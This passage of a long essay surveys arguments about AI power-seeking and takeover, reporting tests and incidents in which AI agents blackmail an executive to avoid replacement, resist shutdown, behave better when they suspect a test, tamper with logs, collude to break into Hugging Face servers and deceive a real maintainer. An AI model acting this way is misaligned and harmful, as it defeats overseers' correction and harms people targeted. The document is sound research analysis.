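A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value is the total reward it brings, with later rewards counting for less. If the discount rate γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy has the highest possible value.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take many possible reward functions, find how well the best policy would do under each one, and average the results:

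Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the value of the best policy that starts from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it starts. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a state that the agent can never leave, its power is 1/2, the average of one random draw. If it can move in one step to either of two states and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three such states, its power is 3/4.

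### One ending or three

Suppose a robot can take one of two actions. One switches it off, and the other takes it to a junction with exits to a workshop, a garden and a harbour. All four outcomes are permanent, and only the robot's long-run average reward counts, so rewards along the way make no difference.

If we draw the rewards for the four endings independently from the same continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each ending is equally likely to be the best. The junction is optimal whenever the best ending is the workshop, the garden or the harbour, which is 3 cases out of 4. A junction with n exits is optimal in n/(n+1) of cases, or about 91% for ten exits and 99% for ninety-nine.

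The theorem itself doesn't require the rewards to come from the same distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. The 10 goes to the off state in 6 of these, and the junction is optimal in the other 18. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most". They proved that, whatever the rewards are, at least as many rearrangements favour the action with more options as favour the one with fewer.

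This holds when the agent follows an optimal policy in a world with a finite number of states. The futures one action opens up must also include a copy of the futures the other opens up, meaning that swapping the names of states would make the copy match the original. The agent must have no other way to reach those futures.

These symmetries are hard to find, so Turner and colleagues also proved a version of the result that compares only where the agent could end up. It applies to more environments, but only to agents that maximise their long-run average reward. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while escaping leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any resemble the game's real score. For the same reason, agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

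Seeking power isn't always optimal, even in this model. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a case in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal twice as often. For most goals, the state with more power is a detour, just as going to the city centre is a detour for someone who only wants something from the shop next door.

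Turner and colleagues say that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. Real systems rarely learn optimal policies and seldom have complete information about their surroundings. They may also be unable to find options that are available in theory. In one example, a state leads to three endings, but two of them can each be reached only by one action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find those two, so in practice it has more power in a neighbouring state with only two endings, both easy to reach.

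They add that a real system's reward function isn't arbitrary, because designers usually try to choose good rewards. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they admit that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers anyone else.

### Does the counting tell us what a system would do?

Thorstad thinks the theorem is even further from showing a risk of catastrophe. An agent that wants to save the whales also seeks power in the theorem's sense, since it tries to put itself in the best position to do so. He also points out that shutdown avoidance is normally used in the argument to explain why people might be unable to stop a system that was already trying to take control, not why a system would try. That seems right, but if a system resists shutdown for any reason, people lose one of the main ways to correct its mistakes.

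His most damaging objection is to how the theorem counts options. Suppose engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If the robot at the fork had six permanent ways to count sheep instead of one off state, counting sheep would be optimal in 6 cases out of 9.

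Thorstad concludes that either engineers may be able to solve the problem by building Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second case, we can infer little about what the agent would choose from the number of states. The answer depends on how we list the possibilities, as it does with the random line in Bertrand's paradox.

A defender could reply that the differences between a workshop and a harbour matter for many goals, while the differences between two ways of counting sheep don't. This is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals an agent is likely to have, and the theorem is attractive largely because it seems not to need such a claim.

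Thorstad also doubts that rearranged goals are relevant to real agents. In his example, he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't show he could easily have had those values. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, he would commit a crime under most rearrangements, but he is no more likely to actually commit one. Similarly, if training gives a system even an imperfect grasp of what people value, most rearrangements of its goals may never have been likely.

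### What random desires would lead to

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and he still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. He gives each complete way the world could turn out a random number for how well it would satisfy the agent. The numbers are independent of one another, and each is drawn from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is doing nothing.

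Gallow does find three biases. When there are more than two options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results averages good results with bad, so it is less likely to be the best or the worst available. In his example, three acts have a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of being chosen, instead of a third each. The agent also tends to preserve its desires, as Bostrom expected, and to choose acts that give it more choices later, as the robot at the fork does.

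Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement in themselves. If an AI is very disruptive, its survival may even leave more to chance than its shutdown. He concludes that the biases he does find "at best weakly support" the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Uncertainty about where each choice leads can change the result for the robot. Suppose its desires follow a normal distribution, as Gallow assumes for some of his results. If shutdown leads to one certain world but each exit from the junction could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, the chance that the junction is the better choice falls from 75% to about 65%. If each exit leads to one certain world but shutdown could lead to any of four, that chance rises from 75% to about 83%.

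The bias towards later choices can still be strong when one act leaves far more of them open, as in the example with ninety-nine exits. But someone has to show that gaining power leaves far more choices open in real decisions. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

### From random goals to trained ones

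Developers don't pick goals at random, so a useful theorem would have to account for training. Thorstad mentions Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 work on trained agents and Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 work on "retargetable" decision-makers, which someone can redirect by changing a parameter. He expects many of his objections to apply to later theorems that build on Turner's.

One approach is to assume that training determines how a system values situations it has met, but not how it values new ones. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training has taught the robot to value shutdown at 0.9. It then discovers n new options and values each at an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one beats shutdown is 1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>, which is 27% for three options, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. A robot that had accepted shutdown in every test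 might therefore resist it once it was capable enough to have many alternatives.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption of independence. Someone who has learned not to rob old ladies will probably not blackmail them either, even if nobody ever mentioned blackmail, because the reasons for rejecting both are similar. If training gives a system a general respect for people's decisions, it may reject all fifty new ways to defy them. But if training teaches it only to accept shutdown in the situations that developers test, it may favor some of the fifty.

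### When cooperation pays

Even a system that would benefit from controlling people might do better by cooperating with them. If cooperation would achieve a share c of its goal, complete control would achieve all of it, and a failed bid for control would achieve none, then a bid that succeeds with probability p achieves a share p of the goal on average. The system therefore has a reason to try only if p is greater than c.

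A system that wants one company's accounts to be in order may get 99% of what it wants by doing its job, so it would need a better than 99% chance of success to have a reason to seize power. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values the trillionth as much as the first, would accept much lower odds. If it could make a million times as many paperclips with the whole planet as with one factory, any chance better than one in a million would be enough. The dangerous goals are therefore those for which each additional unit is worth as much as the last.

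If a failed bid for power still achieves a share f of the goal, and cooperating achieves a share c, the bid is worthwhile for the system only if its chance of success is above (c − f)/(1 − f). With c at 50% and f at 40%, that threshold is only about 17%. People can raise it by making cooperation more rewarding or by ensuring that a system gains nothing from a failed attempt.

A system that cares about people may not want control even if it is certain to succeed, because it counts their loss against its gain. Thorstad takes the same position on bank robbery. Such a system is much more reassuring than one that holds back only because it might fail.

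Trade is a less reliable reason for peace. As long as AI systems need people to make chips and run power stations, both sides can gain from trade. But a more capable system might build its own power stations or seize existing ones, so it would gain less from trade just as a takeover became more likely to succeed. Bostrom warned that a system that cooperates only to serve its goal will stop when cooperation no longer does so. How likely a takeover could become to succeed depends on what people could do to prevent it.

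### Short and limited goals

A short-term goal usually gives a system little reason to take such risks. Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology first would be irrational, because that would delay the delivery. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) concentrates on systems with broad goals for much the same reason.

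A strong preference for early rewards has a similar effect. If a system discounts the future by 10% a day, a reward a month away counts about 4% as much as one today, and a reward a year away counts for almost nothing. When γ is zero, the robot at the fork considers only the next state. If the rewards for the off state and the junction come from the same distribution, it is equally likely to choose either.

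Limiting the size of a system's goal is less reliable. Bostrom described an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to recheck the count, as long as nothing else seemed more worthwhile. A system that stops when it is 99% sure, or whose goals give even slight weight to leaving other people's resources alone, would have much less reason to continue. Developers therefore need to limit a system's effort as well as its target.

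*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that the convergence argument tends to assume an agent with one overriding goal, whereas humans and other evolved agents don't have a single utility function. This is a good objection to stories in which everything a machine does serves the goal of making paperclips. But a system with several goals isn't necessarily safe, since power might help with all of them. Thorstad would leave the bank alone because some of his goals concern other people, but a system with ten goals might have none that concern other people.

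Control over people would be useful for a great many long-term goals, and neither Thorstad nor Gallow gives much reason to doubt that. But that doesn't mean almost any goal would make taking control the best choice. The narrower claim that survives is that a capable system has a strong reason to seek control if its goals are open-ended and concern the distant future, it gives little weight to what people would lose, and its chance of success is high enough to make trying better for it than cooperating. Companies have commercial reasons to build systems that pursue long projects, so it matters a great deal that training makes those systems give weight to people's interests.

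## What have the systems built so far shown?

Since 2025, researchers have put AI models in invented situations where harming someone would help the model achieve its goal. In July 2026, AI agents being tested attacked real organisations, though nobody had arranged for them to do so. This evidence bears mostly on Ngo's second and third premises, about agency and conflicting goals.

### Blackmail in an invented company

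In its *Agentic Misalignment* tests (2025), Anthropic had 16 models from several developers act as email agents at a fictional company. Each model could read the staff's messages and send its own. In the main scenario, its instructions were to serve American interests. It then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive would replace it that day with a system with opposite goals, and that the executive was having an affair.

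Most of the models at least sometimes threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the replacement. In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement had the same priorities as the company. In a third, the model was safe from replacement but could leak secret blueprints to a rival firm that shared the model's goal. The table gives figures for six models, each based on 100 runs.

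| Model | Blackmail: conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When Anthropic removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone and only one leaked anything, in one of 100 runs. The conflict and the threat therefore caused the behaviour. The particular goal mattered less. Claude Opus 4 leaked blueprints under all eight goals Anthropic tried, though the rate ranged from 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to protect individual autonomy.

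These results support part of the third premise, since models sometimes wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it. They are much weaker evidence about where bad goals come from, because in most versions Anthropic had written the goal into the instructions. The runs in which models faced only the threat of replacement are more informative. Some models there reasoned that self-preservation was critical, while others distrusted the emails or decided that the company would be worse off without them. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

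The 96% blackmail rate comes from a scenario that Anthropic had revised repeatedly to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave, so it does not estimate how often a model would blackmail a real employer. Anthropic had also closed off the honest alternatives, for example by having the emails imply that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the rest of the board. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. But explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage only cut its blackmail rate to 37%, so such instructions were not a dependable safeguard.

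### Do models resist being switched off?

Schlatter and colleagues tested shutdown more directly in 2025. They gave models a series of simple questions and told them partway through that requesting the next question would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. In the most extreme case, a model resisted in 97% of runs.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but adds that most of the results for the other twelve models could just as well be evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes that finding from two further claims, that some future systems will probably resist in some situations and that they will do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The argument for existential risk depends on the second claim. A model that carries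 on with a quiz may only be giving more weight to the instruction to finish than to the instruction to stop.

The tests are weak evidence for the fourth premise, about control, because anyone could have stopped these models by other means.

### When a model knows it is being tested

Another problem with all such experiments is that the model may realise nothing is at stake. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In one of them, o3, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also became more likely to write in their reasoning that they were being tested, and they misbehaved less when they wrote this. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models thought they were being tested.

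Anthropic had found the same pattern. It asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the blackmail scenario was a test. In 500 runs, the model called it a test 65% of the time and real 21%. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of the runs it called a test and 55% of those it called real. What a model writes doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision, so we can't be sure it believed what it said about the scenario.

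This finding weakens the objection that models misbehave in these experiments only because they are playing a part in an obvious fiction. If that were the only reason, Claude Opus 4 should have misbehaved more when it called the scenario a test. The finding also makes good results weaker evidence against the third premise, because a model that recognises a test may pass it whatever its goals are.

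### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to exploit one particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents without the filters that normally block such work. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

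Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what went wrong. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July.

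Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They soon worked out the flags by another route, but a published paper about ExploitGym led them to believe that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped Hugging Face's private data would contain clues about how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The reasons overlapped:

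- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it;
- 89 wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts;
- 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure;
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

Understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more. Either way, the attack was pointless because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting what they already had.

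The incident supports the part of the second premise about flexible planning. The agents divided up the work, passed on their notes when their time was running out and kept looking for new routes for days. They did this to pass the test, and the incident gives no sign that they had goals beyond that.

It is stronger evidence for the third premise, because the agents understood what people wanted. They often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered telling a human, and none that did.

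The Hugging Face incident is also the clearest real example so far of instrumental reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that shifted from doing what would help with their own tasks to collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. Some risked ruining their own scores so that others could learn from the result. This counts against the hope that AI systems would be too divided to act together, at least when they are copies of the same model. Their coordination was far from perfect, though, as some agents ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way.

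A few agents, however, refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, and the first dropped it. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

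Deception was common among the agents, but it was nearly always aimed at the scorer. At least a fifth of those examined were inclined to tamper with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. A system that planned to take control would have to deceive people, so the difference between deceiving a scorer and deceiving people matters for the fourth premise.

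Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their work. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They didn't have time to check the list of motives carefully. OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

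Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI examined that itself. OpenAI found that unauthorised probing of computer systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original got hold of the original, copied it and earned a high reward. This case involved one of the most capable models in the world, whereas Thorstad had objected that many of the known cases of faulty rewards involve very simple agents.

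### The UK institute's 122 runs

Later that month, something similar happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

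Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. These numbers are small, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so the percentages could easily be very different in another set of runs.

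That agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used those messages.

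AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that the agent could solve the challenge only by exceeding its scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI had thought this unnecessary for models that had been through alignment training.

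The security writer Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The term fits a system that does what it was asked to do, but in a way the person asking would never have accepted.

These runs also bear on the third premise. In them, an agent set out to deceive human beings, which was rare at Hugging Face. AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that the people were real, and its findings so far are mixed.

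### The case for a calmer view

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and co-authors argue that people who study AI scheming risk repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes human language in the 1970s. They say the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes and read human traits into their animals. Like a chimpanzee's apt combination of signs, a striking line from a model's reasoning is hard to interpret, even though it is easy to quote.

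This warning is fair for the quotations from Hugging Face, which AI systems picked out of an enormous amount of text. It applies less to Anthropic's experiment, which had control conditions and 100 runs for each figure. The intrusion into Hugging Face is documented, whatever the agents intended.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its published report on the model's abilities and risks, rates the risk from misalignment as low. Anthropic is judging its own product, but Coxon and Hubinger also thought the danger from present models was low. A low rating for one model is weak evidence about the third premise, which concerns systems much more capable than people.

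*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) makes the more hopeful claim in its title. If AI systems can do much of the work of correcting other AI systems, corrections might keep pace with the models, which would count against the third premise. But any researcher, human or AI, has to detect a failure before correcting it, so models that behave better during tests than otherwise would still be a problem.

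OpenAI offers some evidence that ordinary precautions work. After the incident, it measured how often a model broke into computer systems it should not have accessed during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI's customers get. These results are preliminary, and a hundredfold drop is less reassuring when agents run many times. If agents did this in 10% of runs without precautions and 0.1% with them, a million runs with precautions would still include about a thousand break-ins.

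### Predicted behaviour or badly set tasks?

People who accept the second species argument can read the two incidents as early cases of what it predicts. Agents with a goal met obstacles, acquired access that nobody had given them, deceived whoever stood in the way and carried on although they knew it was wrong. The other reading is that testers gave powerful hacking tools an impossible task and did not contain them well. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of circumstances, but also a "warning shot".

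Good evidence supports the second reading. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they worked. An agent that could finish its task properly usually had no reason to misbehave.

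But the two readings are less opposed than they seem. Bad tasks explain why the agents looked for another way, though they don't explain why agents that recognised a route as forbidden so often took it instead of reporting that the task was broken. A human contractor given an impossible job would not normally break the law to pass inspection. At AISI, agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Real work also includes many badly specified tasks, so a system needs to be safe even when its instructions are flawed.

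The evidence shows that current training can produce agents that knowingly break rules and gather power to finish a job, which is a substantial part of the second and third premises. The argument also needs agents with a large-scale goal that outlasts the job, and nobody has yet shown that any of these agents had one. Their goal was to pass a test, so the first reading claims too much if it treats them as small versions of a system that aims to rule.

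The most direct way to separate the readings is to repeat the tests with the faults removed. Researchers could give the same models tasks they can solve, clearly forbid them to go outside the task, and provide an easy way to report a problem and stop without penalty. If the break-ins almost disappear, bad tasks were the main cause. If agents still take forbidden access when an honest option is available and easy, the fault lies in the goals they learned in training. The models would have to be unable to recognize the test, which is getting harder to arrange, so records of agents doing ordinary work may turn out to be better evidence than any experiment.

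The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Neither question was within the scope of the outside investigation at OpenAI. It would also help to know whether agents that have passed a test keep their stolen access and use it in later, unrelated jobs, because that would be hard to explain as a response to an impossible task.

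## Could such systems take control from humans?

A system with reason to seize control may still be unable to. Ngo's fourth premise is that AIs much more intelligent than humans would succeed. Whether they would depends partly on how fast they arrive. If capabilities grow over decades, people can study each generation of systems and correct their mistakes, but there may not be time for this if AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months.

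### Can AI improve itself into superintelligence?

I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but that follows only if each improvement makes the next one easy enough. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the 73rd is about a thousand times better than the original.

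In Bostrom's version of the idea, the rate of improvement equals the design effort going into AI divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If AI systems supply more and more of the effort and the difficulty stays low, improvement accelerates. In one of his models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and then approaches infinity.

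Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put far more money and labour into chip research, as its productivity fell eighteen-fold.

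Even slightly diminishing returns can limit how far a system improves itself. If the first round of self-improvement brings a gain of 10%, and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, the system never reaches three times its original ability.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. And he warns against extending a curve just because it is steep. A well-known model from 1960, for example, implied that world population would become infinite by 2026.

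Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, though, because effort can grow faster than difficulty. If the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last but AI systems can now do four times as much work, it arrives in half the time. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. The dispute is therefore about whether effort or difficulty grows faster, which people can try to measure.

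The claim he mainly doubts, that machines will soon surpass humans by as much as humans surpass mice, is also more extreme than Ngo's premise. A system might not need to be that far ahead to take control.

### What the laboratories' figures show

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff quickly went from writing everything themselves, to getting snippets of code from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent, and code output per person has risen eightfold.

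OpenAI's spending has risen even more steeply. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June and $600 in late August. The steepest rise began in late July.

These figures come from companies that sell coding agents, and they measure code and spending, not improvements in AI. A researcher who has eight times as much code may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish. METR looked directly for improvements in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. The Decoder reports that six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions when they tried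 to improve on a record from March 2026. By METR's estimate, people would have needed about $10,000 worth of work for a 4% gain.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out what these figures would have to show. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power a developer needs to train a system to a given level of ability. On one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. They then ask whether progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their basic model it happens when

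a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another:

- a is the direct effect of existing efficiency on the pace of new improvements, which is low if ideas are getting harder to find;
- b is the effect of AI capabilities on that pace;
- c is the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities.

If a is 0.2, b is 1 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.7, so each advance leads to a proportionally smaller one and growth slows. If AI becomes a better researcher and b rises to 2, the total is 1.2 and growth accelerates. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee acceleration, because a machine that replaces every researcher still has to solve the same hard problems.

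Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with an index of capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow 2.4-fold at 9% per point and fourfold at 15%.

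On this evidence, the feedback is real but not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The margin is not very comforting, because the 9% has been rising recently and the data are poor. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI models for research. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers who wrote the paper said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

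An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, but improves much less at work that would give it influence over an economy.

The threshold may be hard to detect in advance. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares self-improvement to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that shows whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. In its model, a system can pass the threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be rapid without any self-amplification. The speed of new releases is therefore not a reliable warning.

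### Does greater intelligence bring power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that even rapid progress in AI laboratories would quickly change who controls the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations must change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned them around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period.

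They also argue that people should worry more about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, than about intelligence. Humans today are far more powerful than their distant ancestors mainly because they have better technology, and AI adds to that technology. An AI system gains power when people connect it to things that matter. People can do this gradually, after the system has proved reliable in less important work, and can use ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs and limiting each system to the access it needs.

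OpenAI found that standard precautions could cut break-ins by more than a hundredfold, which supports the claim about ordinary control. The claim about slow adoption is less reassuring. Slow adoption limits the power people choose to give a system, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face used access nobody had given them. AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would start, have also been very quick to adopt their own products.

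Grace reaches some of the same conclusions with different arguments. Humans owe their power largely to shared knowledge and cooperation, so she thinks a system slightly cleverer than any one person would be no match for a whole society. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest mathematicians of his time, working on it. An AI system may also have no wages, property or vote, and it doesn't get richer by working well if its owners keep what it earns.

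She lists several other things that could narrow the gap between AI systems and people:

- People have AI tools too. An agent that makes art would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in 2022.
- Some tasks leave little room to do better than humans. No machine can predict the weather very far ahead, because small errors in the data grow too quickly.
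- Employers may prefer people to systems they can't trust, even if the systems are somewhat better at the job.
- Money, allies and social standing also bring power. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, on the estimates she cites.

These are good reasons to doubt that a single, slightly superhuman system would take over quickly. As Grace recognises, they are weaker reasons to doubt that a large population of much more capable systems would. She says the outcome probably depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it goes towards getting power. Systems that together could think only slightly better than von Neumann probably couldn't take control, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

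The comparison between people also covers a narrow range, since humans all think at about the same speed and can't copy themselves. Even if differences in IQ bring humans little power, that may not tell us much about machines that can think faster and copy themselves. The point about trust concerns what employers would be wise to do, but companies kept using agents in 2026 after seeing them break rules.

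Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### Would people have chances to stop it?

Even if a dangerous system could in principle become powerful enough to take control, people might stop it at one of several points along the way, which Swoboda, Uuk and others call checkpoints. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent and tamperproof computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if a machine was trying to wipe them out and would turn it off. He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, though he worries mainly about misuse.

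Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, gave a fuller version of this argument in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argue that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, chip-making and power generation were all automated. They expect this to take a long time, partly because robots are improving more slowly than software, and people could stop automating at any stage. A system would also need access to weapons, which governments can refuse to give it.

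They add that intelligence hasn't generally determined which species survive. Hundreds of millions of years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped kill three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. This is evidence against the claim that more intelligent species naturally eliminate others, but it also shows that something can cause mass extinction without intending to or competing directly with its victims.

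Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the case as a formal argument:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the economy, giving it access to weapons and failing to switch it off.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
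4. Humans can therefore prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

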